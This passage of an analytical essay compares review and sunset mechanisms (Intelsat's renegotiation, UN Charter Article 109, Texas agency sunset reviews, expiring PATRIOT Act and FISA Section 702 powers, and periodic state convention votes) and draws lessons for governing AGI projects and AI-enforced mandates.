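The Europeans also relied on this default in their argument. The US proposed to close the first conference on 21 March 1969, less than four weeks after it opened, and to decide disputed questions by vote. The Dutch embassy replied for sixteen European governments in a note of January 1969, reproduced in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers*. They saw no need for a closing date and wanted to proceed by consensus, at least at first. They argued that members who had invested large sums should not have to accept a new use of their money against their wishes, and that the interim arrangements would continue until everyone agreed.

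The United States, which gained most from the interim terms, feared that one or a few members would use a consensus rule to block the definitive arrangements, so it pressed for a quick vote. The countries that wanted change defended their right to take longer. A dominant member may prefer to renegotiate quickly while it still has most of the technology, and the Europeans had reason to expect better terms as their own industry improved.

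The 1964 interim agreement also had no rule for replacing it. A US paper of 12 November 1968 described unanimous approval as unlikely. It suggested that the conference adopt the text by a two-thirds vote and that the new agreement take effect once perhaps two-thirds of the old members accepted it. But a dissenting member could deny at every step that the vote bound it. English, a lawyer for Comsat, concluded in a draft paper for the US delegation (1969, in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*) that the new terms could take effect without every old member if those left out received a fair financial settlement. Paying off a dissenter is possible when members own shares in satellites, but it would be much harder under a treaty that divides military power.

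### Twenty-seven months of talks

The committee delivered its report in December 1968, and the US opened the conference on 24 February 1969, within the time that Article IX allowed. The head of the American delegation, Leonard Marks, thought one meeting would be enough. Abbott Washburn, who became chairman of the delegation in December 1969, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the conference took 27 months.

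The US had circulated its opening position in October 1967, proposing to tie each member's votes to its use of the satellites, with a ceiling of 50 percent for any one country. Comsat would remain the manager under contracts that the parties would renegotiate periodically. The governing body could propose a different manager only with two-thirds of the votes, and the US would have enough votes to prevent that, so Comsat could have managed the network for as long as the US wanted.

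The outcome of the talks differed greatly from that proposal. Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and delegates agreed on the remaining points in May 1971. The definitive agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the interim one. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the agreement took effect in February 1973.

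| | Interim terms, 1964 | US proposal, 1967 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 61.0 percent, falling to 50.6 at the lowest | In proportion to use, up to 50 percent | In proportion to use, up to 40 percent |
| Manager | Comsat, with no end date | Comsat, under renewable contracts | Comsat for six years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Separate satellites for a region | Not allowed | Allowed for domestic traffic only | Allowed after a review whose findings do not bind |
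| Assembly of all members | None | Decisions need holders of two-thirds of shares | One vote per country |

The 40 percent ceiling ended the US veto over every decision of the governing committee. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) also created an Assembly of Parties in which the US had one vote, like every other country. The Assembly's powers were limited, however. If countries planned a regional satellite that would damage Intelsat's business, for example, the Assembly could only recommend that they drop the plan.

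The US kept much of its influence through delay. The definitive terms took effect more than three years after the target date of 1 January 1970, and the US majority lasted eight and a half years from the signing of the interim agreement. Comsat's contract as manager then ran until 1979, after which Intelsat was to contract work out to it "to the maximum extent practicable". MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the Americans had wanted influence mainly over early decisions, above all the type of satellite. By the time the definitive terms took effect, members had already built a global network with the geostationary satellites that the US preferred.

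### Why the Americans gave way

The US could have prevented this result. Two-thirds of the old members, together holding two-thirds of the quotas, had to accept the definitive agreement, so it could not take effect without American consent. If the US had refused, Article XV would have kept the interim terms in force.

One reason for the US to consent was that it needed other countries to take part, since having the most votes would have meant little in a network that few countries used. An international call by satellite requires a ground station at each end, and foreign governments had to build the stations or allow someone else to. Governments also allocated radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote. MacAskill and Hadshar add that the US wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which it would have spoiled by imposing a system on everyone else.

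Other countries were also becoming able to manage without the US. Foreign companies did 0.9 percent of the work, by value, on the Intelsat II satellites and about 35 percent on Intelsat IV. US officials attributed the increase partly to European effort and partly to American manufacturers' partnerships abroad. They estimated that European participation had added $4.4 million to the cost of Intelsat IV, so Comsat had already been paying for cooperation. A US paper of December 1968 warned that the government would have to share industrial skills willingly to reduce the pressure for separate satellite systems. France was already arguing for separate ownership of some satellites.

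The American majority was shrinking as well. By mid-1968 the entry of new members had reduced the British quota from 8.4 to 7.3 percent, and the same proportional cut would have left the US with about 53 percent. Under the interim terms the US share couldn't fall much further. But Washburn recalled that Comsat expected traffic elsewhere to grow faster than American traffic, so any system based on use would gradually reduce the US share. He thought Comsat's managers saw the organisation's evolution as inevitable and wanted an outcome that worked for both Comsat and Intelsat.

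Washburn led the American side and chaired the whole conference, and he was describing his own success fourteen years later, so his account may make the concessions sound more willing than they were. He did remember that James McCormack, Comsat's chairman when the talks began, seemed to take the result as a personal defeat. Papers written before and during the talks support the rest of his account reasonably well, since they show officials worrying about rival systems and looking for ways to keep other members content.

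Article IX probably mattered too, though less than the American need for partners. It required the US to call the conference on a known date, which let other governments prepare joint positions. Without it, the US could have kept delaying the talks, though nobody can say for how long, because the same pressures from traffic and foreign industry would have continued.

### The date in the UN Charter

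In 1945 the great powers would not join a United Nations that could act against them. The Charter therefore gave the US, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China a veto over the Security Council's main decisions and over changes to the Charter. Many smaller countries objected at the founding conference in San Francisco. Several wanted another conference after a fixed number of years, when they might have more bargaining power, to reconsider the whole arrangement.

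The first paragraph of Article 109 of the UN Charter allowed the members to call a review conference at any time by a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and the votes of any seven of the eleven members of the Security Council. Under the third paragraph, if no conference had been held before the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda, and would need only a simple majority of the Assembly and the votes of any seven Council members. Because any seven Council votes were enough, no permanent member could veto the call.

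The second paragraph of Article 109 greatly limited what the third offered. A change recommended by the conference would take effect only after two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, had ratified it. A conference could propose abolishing the veto, but any of the five could block the change by refusing to ratify it.

In September 1955, as the tenth session approached, British and American diplomats exchanged drafts of a resolution. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* contains both. The British text would have declared a conference desirable "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee of eleven, including the five permanent members, to advise on the timing. The committee could have waited until 1960 to report. The American text was firmer, since it included a decision to hold a conference and called for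 recommendations within a year. But it required "auspicious international circumstances", and the telegram explained that the preparatory commission could recommend putting off any decision on the date.

On 21 November 1955 the General Assembly decided in resolution 992 (X) to hold a conference at an appropriate time, and set up a committee of all UN members to consider the date, place and procedures. The Security Council concurred in December, over Soviet opposition. The Assembly renewed the committee's mandate several times, but the committee stopped reporting after 1967 without proposing a date.

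In 1955 the General Assembly could have fixed a date for a conference to review the UN Charter, but most members voted for a resolution without one. Their choice was reasonable at the time. The Soviet Union opposed a review and could refuse to ratify any amendment, so a conference held during the Cold War might have produced months of argument and no amendment. The permanent members did not have to veto the conference, because their power to block amendments discouraged other members from holding it.

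Resolution 992 (X) also used up the only automatic step in Article 109, and the Charter set no second date. In 1965, after enlarging the Council, the members amended the article's first paragraph so that a conference now needs the votes of nine Council members. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, they left the third paragraph's reference to seven votes unchanged because the Assembly and the Council had already acted on that paragraph in 1955. If the question had returned to the agenda every ten years, members who found 1955 a bad moment could have tried again in 1965 or 1995 without first winning a vote to reopen it.

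### Amendments without a conference, and the new campaign

The Charter did change while the committee waited. In December 1963 the Assembly adopted amendments that enlarged the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen and the Economic and Social Council from eighteen to twenty-seven. They came into force in August 1965, and a later amendment doubled the Economic and Social Council to fifty-four. Members made these changes through the Charter's ordinary amendment procedure, which also requires all five permanent members to ratify.

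Of the five permanent members, only China voted for enlarging the Security Council in 1963. France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and the US and the United Kingdom abstained. All five ratified it within twenty months. A large majority can therefore change the minds of governments that are legally free to refuse, at least when those governments give up little. The enlargement added seats for other countries, but the permanent members kept their own seats and their veto.

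By 2025 a civil-society coalition called Article 109 was campaigning for the conference that members had put off seventy years before. The Assembly has still not called it. Under the first paragraph of the article, calling it requires the votes of 129 of the UN's 193 members and nine of the fifteen members of the Security Council. Campaigners can argue from resolution 992 (X) that the UN has already decided to hold the conference and has only to choose a date. But a government that opposes it can reply, as in 1955, that the time is not yet appropriate.

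Even if the campaign wins a conference, any recommendation would need a two-thirds vote there and ratification by all five permanent members. The precedent of 1963 offers some hope for proposals that leave the veto alone, such as new Council seats without a veto or a change in how members choose the Secretary-General, but little for abolishing the veto, which was the main grievance in 1945.

### Why one promise led to a revision

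The dominant countries could block the result in both organisations, so that power does not explain the difference between them. The wording of the two texts explains part of it. Article IX of Intelsat's interim agreement required a conference and named the government that had to call it. Article 109 of the UN Charter required only a vote on whether to hold one, and the members voted to hold it without setting a date.

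But a firmer text would probably not have been enough at the UN. Even if Article 109 had required a conference in 1955, the Soviet Union could still have refused every amendment. Intelsat's other members did better because the US had something to lose by refusing them. It wanted their traffic, ground stations and political support, and it risked facing rival satellites if they grew too dissatisfied.

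The permanent members needed smaller countries to join the UN in 1945. Once those countries had joined, the veto no longer depended on their goodwill, because a government uses it by voting no. The veto was also a legal right, so it did not shrink as the American lead in satellites did. By 1955 France and the United Kingdom were weaker relative to the US and the Soviet Union than they had hoped to be, but they still had the same veto power as those two countries.

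MacAskill's argument that temporary terms helped bring other countries into Intelsat is well supported, since American officials had predicted this before the Rome meeting. The founders of the UN Charter also promised revision, and this helped persuade countries to sign. A promise of revision can win signatures whether or not anyone later keeps it, so the number of countries that sign is not evidence that the dominant party will give way.

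Intelsat is much weaker evidence that a time limit can end a dominant position. Its interim agreement had no expiry date, and its members missed the target date by three years. It does show that a review clause can lead to real change when the dominant party still needs the others. It also raises a doubt about hard deadlines. If the interim terms had expired on 1 January 1970, they would have lapsed between the first and second conferences, when the network already reached every inhabited continent. The members would probably have agreed on an extension. The Europeans might have got concessions in return, or the US might have threatened to run the satellites alone. The outcome would have depended on who could more easily walk away.

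MacAskill and Hadshar present Intelsat as one possible model for an AGI project and acknowledge how much the comparison depends on bargaining power. In the 1960s, both sides of the Intelsat negotiations expected the American lead to shrink. If American dominance in AI increased instead, they note, the US might be less willing to trade later influence for early control. But they also argue that the US depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan's TSMC makes advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce them, and neither company can be replaced for now.

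That dependence would be strongest while the project was buying its chips and the members were still negotiating the interim terms. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it could end once the US owned enough chips to develop AGI. The draft treaty schedules its renegotiation for up to five years after AGI arrives. By then the allies might already have supplied what the US needed from them, and AI systems might do much of the work that once required foreign engineers. The allies could insist on a conference, as Intelsat's members did in 1969, but they might have no more influence over its result than the UN's smaller members had in 1955.

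## Sunset laws in the United States: state agencies and surveillance powers

The founders of Intelsat and the United Nations promised to reconsider their arrangements, but the arrangements would have continued if nobody had kept the promise. American legislatures have used a stronger device, the sunset clause, for half a century. Colorado created the first general sunset process for state agencies in 1976. Texas followed in 1977, when scandals had damaged public confidence in government, and 34 more states have since adopted some version of it, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*

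Many states soon gave up sunset reviews, which took a lot of time and ended few agencies. By the time Richard Kearney published *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (1990), about a dozen of the 36 states that had adopted sunset laws had repealed or suspended them. This was easy to do because a sunset law is an ordinary statute, so a legislative majority can cancel every deadline with one vote and leave the agencies with no end date.

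### Abolition by default in Texas

Most Texas state agencies expire on a date set by law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, typically for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the process. An agency first writes a self-evaluation. The commission's staff, about 30 people in 2017 according to the Texas Comptroller, then study the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish a report. They start by asking whether the state still needs the agency. Their criteria now include whether the agency uses AI systems and how it oversees them.

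The commission has 12 members. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, appoints five senators and one member of the public, and the speaker of the House appoints five representatives and one member of the public. The members hold a hearing and vote on what to recommend. A bill then goes to the legislature, which can amend or reject it. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

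The agency's officials can lobby, but they have no vote on its survival, and they cannot gain time by stalling because the agency expires unless the legislature renews it. Texas is good evidence that a deadline can bind a body when someone else controls the deadline, but we cannot infer much from it about a regime that decides on its own renewal.

By September 2025 the commission had conducted 603 reviews. According to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, Texas had abolished 42 agencies and programs outright, or about one for every fourteen reviews, and had abolished another 54 while merging them or transferring their work. The commission's summary does not give the number of agencies continued. Subtracting the abolitions leaves 507 reviews, or 84 percent, but that figure overstates how many agencies the legislature chose to continue, because some reviews covered bodies that the process cannot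 abolish, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution.

The low rate of abolition could mean that most Texas agencies are useful or that agencies are good at defending themselves, and the deadline alone doesn't show which. The commission also reports that 80 percent of its recommendations to the legislature have become law since 2001. That suggests real influence, although the commission is made up mostly of legislators, who can guess what other legislators will accept.

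In 2009 the Texas legislature adjourned without continuing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation, the largest in the state. A fight over a voter identification bill had stalled the House in the last days of the session. The governor had to call a special session to extend the agencies. Few Texans wanted to abolish the Department of Transportation, but without a vote to continue it, the law would have abolished it anyway. Madison had warned Jefferson about this kind of accident.

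Legislators can avoid such accidents by moving the dates. In a 2023 bill, the Texas Legislature postponed the abolition of the state's Public Finance Authority from 2027 to 2029. A 2025 bill postponed the abolition of the juvenile justice department from 2027 to 2031 and ordered a limited review in the meantime. There were practical reasons for such changes, since the commission has to spread 134 reviews over 12 years with a small staff. But each postponement also lets an agency continue past its original date without the full review that the date was meant to force.

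### What abolition left standing

The Texas Lottery Commission ended on 1 September 2025 because the legislature passed neither of two bills to continue it. Agencies rarely end this way. Reviewers had found that the commission was often passive in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future.

Abolishing the commission removed the people in charge of the lottery and changed some of the rules, but Texans could still buy tickets. In a separate law, the legislature moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, and adopted many of the changes that the reviewers had proposed for the old commission. It also set the lottery program to expire on 1 September 2029, which gave the program four more years before another vote.

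These transfers can accumulate in one agency. A review in 2020 and 2021 found that decades of receiving new or troubled programs had strained the licensing department, which later received the lottery as well. A state can abolish more agencies while its government stays about the same size and becomes concentrated in fewer agencies.

Some reviews did end rules as well as offices. Over two legislative sessions before 2025, the process eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit in trades such as guard dog training and cemetery brokerage, so the more than 100,000 people and businesses that held them no longer needed the state's permission to work. For the imagined country whose AI systems enforce a dead ruler's border closure, the difference between ending a rule and ending an office matters more than the number of agencies abolished. If the mandate expired and the assembly moved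 the permit rule to new AI systems, the border would still be closed even though the institution had ended.

### The PATRIOT Act's expiring powers

Congress has attached expiry dates to some of the most disputed surveillance powers it has granted. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Many members had little time to read the bill, and the expiry dates reassured some who had doubts about it.

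When the deadline came, Congress passed two short extensions and then, in March 2006, made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent. The sunset clause had kept most of the emergency powers temporary for a little over four years. The two provisions that kept an expiry date were roving wiretaps, which follow a target from one phone to another, and Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records with a secret court order. Congress set the same expiry date for a 2004 power to monitor suspected foreign terrorists with no known link to any group.

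Congress postponed the expiry of these three powers from 2009 to 2010, then to early 2011, then by a few months, and then to 1 June 2015. In 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect the phone records of most Americans. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 did not authorise this. The Senate could not agree on a renewal in time, and the three powers lapsed.

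The lapse lasted about a day. On 2 June 2015 the USA FREEDOM Act restored the powers until December 2019 and ended the bulk collection of phone records. Because of the deadline, supporters of the powers needed a bill, and opponents could demand changes in return. The deadlines of 2009, 2010 and 2011 had produced no such change. At that time the public and most of Congress did not know what the NSA was doing, so they could hardly have reviewed it.

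In late 2019 Congress extended the powers by three months in a stopgap spending law. The House passed a renewal on 11 March 2020, but the Senate did not pass it in time, and the powers lapsed on 15 March. The Senate passed an amended version in May, and President Trump then threatened a veto. This time Congress neither restored the powers nor voted to end them. They stayed expired because the House, the Senate and the president each wanted something different.

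### Section 702 and the missed deadline of 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has a longer record of renewal. FISA, enacted in 1978, generally requires the government to show a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each one. The court approves a certification that sets out the procedures for a year, and the agencies then pick the targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages between those targets and Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for an American's communications without a warrant.

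| Expiry date | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed for five years |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended by under three weeks, then renewed to the end of 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended to April 2024 in the annual defence bill, then renewed for two years |
| 20 April 2026 | Extended by ten days |
| 30 April 2026 | Extended to 12 June |
| 12 June 2026 | Passed nothing, and the provision expired |

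Until 2026 Congress had always renewed the power, and the main dispute was over whether the FBI should need a warrant for its searches. A House amendment to require one failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. When the power came up for renewal again in April 2026, House Republican leaders tried a five-year extension with limited reforms, then an 18-month extension with none. Both failed, and the House passed a ten-day extension instead (Newsmax, *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt*, 2026).

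On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 to renew the power until April 2029, as part of an unrelated Senate bill that also barred the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 5 June, 47 to 52. By then the dispute had moved away from surveillance. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats would not support an extension until he withdrew the choice. The House rejected a last temporary extension 198 to 218, according to the Associated Press article *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Trump nominated someone else for the permanent post, but the power expired on 12 June.

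Congress missed the deadline to renew Section 702 for the first time since 2008, but surveillance under the law continued. Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected (Banner and Backbone, *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*).

### Permissions that outlive the law

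The surveillance continued because of a savings clause, under which any order, authorization or directive in force when Section 702 expired stays in force until its own end date. The court had approved a new one-year certification on 17 March 2026. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on the power, calculates that collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the law expired.

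A company that received a directive before the expiry still has to hand over data, and the court can hold it in contempt if it refuses. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the company also keeps its legal protection against lawsuits from customers. A temporary surveillance law from 2007 had a similar clause. A company refused to obey a directive issued under that law, and the law expired in 2008 while the government's request to compel the company was still before the court. The court ruled that the directive was still in force and that the court could still enforce it. An appeal court upheld the order without discussing the effect of the expiry.

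Before the lapse, some supporters of Section 702 doubted that the clause would be enough. In *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*, Shutt reported that Senator Chuck Grassley predicted litigation and a real possibility that collection would stop for a time. Clayton's testimony suggests that any disruption has been small so far, but he still asked for a prompt renewal because internet companies might stop complying. A regime whose AI systems ran the communications network would not have to worry, as US agencies do, about whether outside companies accept its authority.

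A savings clause keeps some powers in force after a law expires, and how long they last depends on what the clause preserves. The clause in Section 702 preserves permissions that last at most a year, and once the law has expired the court has no power under it to approve new ones. If the government obtained a new certification on the last day of a two-year term, it could collect for at most three years in total. The law firm Wiley notes in *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* that the government has in the past sought to renew its directives ahead of an expiry date. The PATRIOT Act's clause had no such time limit and let the expired powers continue in any particular investigation that had begun before the expiry. An investigation of a terrorist group can stay open for decades, so the powers might remain available against that group for just as long.

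An AI-enforced mandate could easily have the same flaw. Suppose the border country's permit rule expires after twenty years, but a savings clause preserves every decision made under it. If the AI systems had given each adult a refusal with no end date, expiry would open the border only for people who had never applied. The drafters could prevent this by giving every decision its own short term, as Congress did with the yearly certifications.

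A savings clause can also make it easier to let a power expire. The Brennan Center told members of Congress that the certifications would keep collection going, so the deadline was no reason to pass a renewal without protections for Americans' privacy. A member who believed that could vote no in June 2026 without fearing blame for an attack in July. Opponents would have faced much more pressure if collection had stopped at the deadline. But the clause also removes some of the urgency, so the real deadline becomes March 2027.

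When that date passes, the agencies will still have some power to watch foreigners. The rest of FISA has no expiry date, so they would generally return to seeking a court order for each target. This partly answers Madison's worry about an interregnum, because the older and stricter law takes over when the temporary one ends. But a sunset clause ends one legal basis for an activity, and the government may look for another that Congress would not control. Six days before the lapse, Grassley and Senator Tom Cotton urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

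### A renewal in somebody else's bill

By early December 2026 Congress had not renewed Section 702. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the only way to renew it that year was to attach it to a larger bill. Negotiators on the annual defence bill were under pressure to include it. More than 25 civil society groups objected that members would have to vote on surveillance and the whole defence budget together, with no separate vote on a warrant. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that the defence bill was also in doubt, because members disagreed about the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Trump said he would oppose a renewal that did not come with his elections bill.

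Congress has long extended expiring powers by attaching them to bills it must pass. It extended Section 702 through a stopgap spending law in 2017 and the defence bill in 2023, and the last PATRIOT Act powers through a spending law in 2019. These are formally reauthorizations, but a member who voted for them may have given no thought to surveillance. Short extensions have a similar effect. A ten-day extension gives negotiators time, but it also keeps the power in force unchanged.

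The timing was also contested. Democrats had won control of the next Congress in the November elections, and it would convene in January 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described an effort by senior Democrats on the intelligence committees to renew the law before then. One of them, Jim Himes, had warned the administration that the new Congress would pass a very different version. If the effort succeeded, members who had just lost their seats would help set the law's terms for years after they left. Expiry dates are supposed to let the present majority decide, but whoever schedules the vote has some say over which majority that is.

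### Whether deadlines bring real review

Legal scholars disagree about how much reconsideration a sunset clause leads to. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) makes the best-known case for expiry dates, using theory and historical examples rather than a statistical comparison. He argues that a legislature facing a new risk knows little at first, so it should decide in stages and use what it learns in between. An expiry date also requires a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, to build a new majority.

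Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a legal and political analysis of budget rules and particular tax breaks, is more critical of expiring provisions. Cost estimates for a tax cut generally cover only the years it is in force, so members of Congress have a reason to set an early expiry date even when they intend to renew the cut. For example, Congress created the tax credit for business research as a temporary measure in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, sometimes retroactively after it had lapsed, and made it permanent in 2015. Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) argues against any general preference for temporary laws.

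Studies of counterterrorism laws have mostly been sceptical too. In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), John Finn looked at antiterrorism laws in several countries and doubted that expiry dates had done much to improve debate. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), Emily Berman examined the American record and stressed the political pressure to renew, since a legislator who lets a power lapse risks blame for the next attack. Both wrote before the lapses of 2015, 2020 and 2026, which show that Congress will sometimes take that risk. Their doubts about the quality of review have held up better. The 2020 lapse became lasting after a veto threat, and a quarrel over an appointment had much to do with the 2026 lapse. Neither followed from a finding that the power was useless.

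None of these scholars could observe the same law with and without an expiry date, so their conclusions rest on the records of particular laws. The record of Section 702 includes some real change. Congress made 56 changes when it renewed the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). One of them put into law the FBI's internal rules for approving searches about Americans. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Congress was not solely responsible for the drop, since the FBI had adopted the rules before Congress enacted them. But the FBI knew the power would soon come up for renewal, which may have encouraged it to tighten its rules.

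The numbers may also be too low. The court that approved the March 2026 certification reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the 2024 law requires. If analysts did not record those searches, the official count might omit them. Members of Congress could not easily check because the ruling was secret. Federal law required the government to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September. It had not done so by 27 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, and two senators accused the administration of hiding the opinion while seeking a renewal.

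This problem would be worse for an AI-enforced mandate. Congress at least had a court that had examined the program, senators with access to secret rulings, and journalists with sources. If the AI systems that enforced a border closure also kept its only records, an assembly would have to decide whether to renew it using figures that the regime supplied. Texas deals with this more sensibly. The agency writes its own evaluation, but the commission's staff then do their own investigation, and members of the public can tell them in confidence what the agency left out.

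### Lobbies and the recurring deadline

Kysar's main objection is that temporary tax breaks let legislators keep raising money from the beneficiaries. A permanent break gives a legislator one chance to ask them for support, while one that expires every two years brings their lobbyists back for each renewal. A legislator who collects contributions from those lobbyists has little reason to make the break permanent or let it expire. Review itself can also attract lobbying. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, has complained that the Texas process gives people a way around the normal route of legislation. A bill that must pass to save an agency is an attractive place to add unrelated provisions.

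Gersen replies that a lobby will pay less for two years of a benefit than for a permanent one, so recurring payments need not add up to more than a single large one. Repeated deadlines also bring back opponents, who would otherwise have to start a repeal campaign on their own. Permanent laws attract lobbying too, as Jefferson had argued, and their beneficiaries may have to win only once.

The reply works better for some laws than others because it assumes that opponents will contest renewal. Companies that claimed the research credit had a strong interest in every renewal, while each taxpayer who paid for it had a tiny one, and the credit survived every deadline until it became permanent. Section 702 had organised critics in both parties, and each renewal since 2017 took at least one short extension, but the warrant requirement the critics wanted did not pass.

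The events of 2026 suggest that politicians as well as lobbies gain leverage from a sunset deadline. House Democrats used the deadline to fight an appointment, Trump tried to use it to pass an elections bill, and House Republicans attached a ban on a digital currency. None of these aims depended on whether the surveillance worked. If an AI system ran a country's courts, police and borders under one charter, anyone who could block its renewal could demand almost anything in return, and the regime could offer favours that no ordinary lobby could match. Separate expiry dates for separate powers would put less at stake in each vote, but would give the public more deadlines to watch.

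## Automatic votes on calling a constitutional convention

Fourteen American states must ask voters every 10, 16 or 20 years, depending on the state, whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. The vote takes place even if the legislature opposes it, whereas legislators decide whether to renew federal surveillance powers or keep Texas state agencies. If voters say yes, they generally elect the delegates, and the delegates' proposals take effect only if voters ratify them.

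New Hampshire adopted the first provision for automatic convention votes in 1792. J. H. Snider, who advocates conventions, traces the common 20-year interval between votes to Jefferson in *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (2026). But Jefferson wanted the old constitution to lapse, whereas under these provisions it stays in force if voters reject a convention. The provisions are review clauses that let voters decide whether the review takes place.

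The intervals below come from Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention*. Most of the results come from *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, a list on Snider's site, concon.info.

| State | Interval | Latest vote | Yes, as a share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 10 years | 2022 | 30 percent |
| Hawaii | 10 years | 2018 | 26 percent |
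| Iowa | 10 years | 2020 | 29 percent |
| New Hampshire | 10 years | 2022 | 34 percent |
| Rhode Island | 10 years | 2024 | 38 percent |
| Michigan | 16 years | 2026 | 24 percent (early count) |
| Connecticut | 20 years | 2008 | 41 percent |
| Illinois | 20 years | 2008 | 33 percent |
| Maryland | 20 years | 2010 | 54 percent |
| Missouri | 20 years | 2022 | 32 percent |
| Montana | 20 years | 2010 | 41 percent |
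| New York | 20 years | 2017 | 17 percent |
| Ohio | 20 years | 2012 | 32 percent |
| Oklahoma | 20 years | 1970 | 24 percent |

Most of these states require a majority of the people who answer the question. Illinois requires either three-fifths of those who answer or a majority of everyone who votes in the election. In Maryland and Hawaii, a voter who leaves the question blank in effect votes against a convention, and blank answers have decided the outcome in both states.

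### No convention since Rhode Island's

Rhode Island held the last convention that resulted from an automatic vote. Voters approved it in 1984 with 53.8 percent in favour, and it met in 1986. Since then the fourteen states have voted 38 times, counting one vote in Hawaii outside the regular schedule, and no convention has followed. More people voted no than yes in 36 of those votes. Between 1965 and 1984, at least seven votes in these states, not all of them automatic, led to conventions.

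A few of the refusals were close. In New Hampshire, the proposal fell 7,235 votes short in 1992 and 6,321 short in 2002. Recent margins have been much wider. In 2024, 62 percent of Rhode Island's voters said no. Michigan's voters also said no on 3 November 2026, and WKAR's *Michigan voters reject constitutional convention, approve campaign finance restrictions* (2026) put the no vote at 75.6 percent with 16 percent of votes counted. Support in Michigan had risen from 23 percent in 1978 to 33 percent in 2010, so the early count suggests it has since fallen.

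In 2026, Michigan voters declined for the fourth time to revise the state's 1963 constitution. Jefferson would have called it the law of another generation, because hardly any of these voters had approved it. The voting age was 21 in 1963, so the youngest people who could have voted for it are now 84.

### Maryland's refusals

Maryland's constitution requires the state legislature, the General Assembly, to ask voters every 20 years whether to call a constitutional convention. If a "majority of voters" at the election favour one, the Assembly must arrange it at its next session, even though the convention might reduce the Assembly's own power.

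In November 1950, Marylanders voted for a convention by 200,439 to 56,998. In a proclamation printed in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1951*, the governor declared that most votes were in favour. The Assembly called no convention, on the stated ground that the yes votes, though 78 percent of the answers, were not a majority of everyone who had voted at that general election. Many people had voted for governor and skipped the convention question. The Assembly had also refused to act after a vote in 1930.

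The legislators had a strong interest in that reading. The constitution of 1867 still set each area's number of seats, and cities had far fewer than their populations warranted. According to the Maryland State Archives' *Index to the Debates of the Constitutional Convention of Maryland, 1967-1968*, the alternatives put too many existing seats at risk. The county results in the *Maryland Manual, 1953-54* fit this account. Baltimore City voted for a convention by six to one and suburban Montgomery County by seven to one, while nine of the 23 counties voted against. The underrepresented areas wanted a convention, but the legislature decided whether to call one.

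The stricter count can also be defended on principle. When Maryland did hold a convention, in 1967 and 1968, a delegate named Weidemeyer proposed writing it into the new constitution. In the *Proceedings and Debates of the 1967 Constitutional Convention*, he imagined an election in which 900,000 people voted for governor and only 100,000 answered the convention question. Just over 50,000 people could then reopen the state's basic law, which he called minority rule. Another delegate, Gallagher, replied that many legislators would fail the same test, since they had won their seats with fewer votes than half the total cast for governor. He called the refusal after the 1950 vote a "frustrating device". The delegates defeated Weidemeyer's amendment by 63 to 19, but voters rejected the whole draft constitution in 1968, so the old wording survived.

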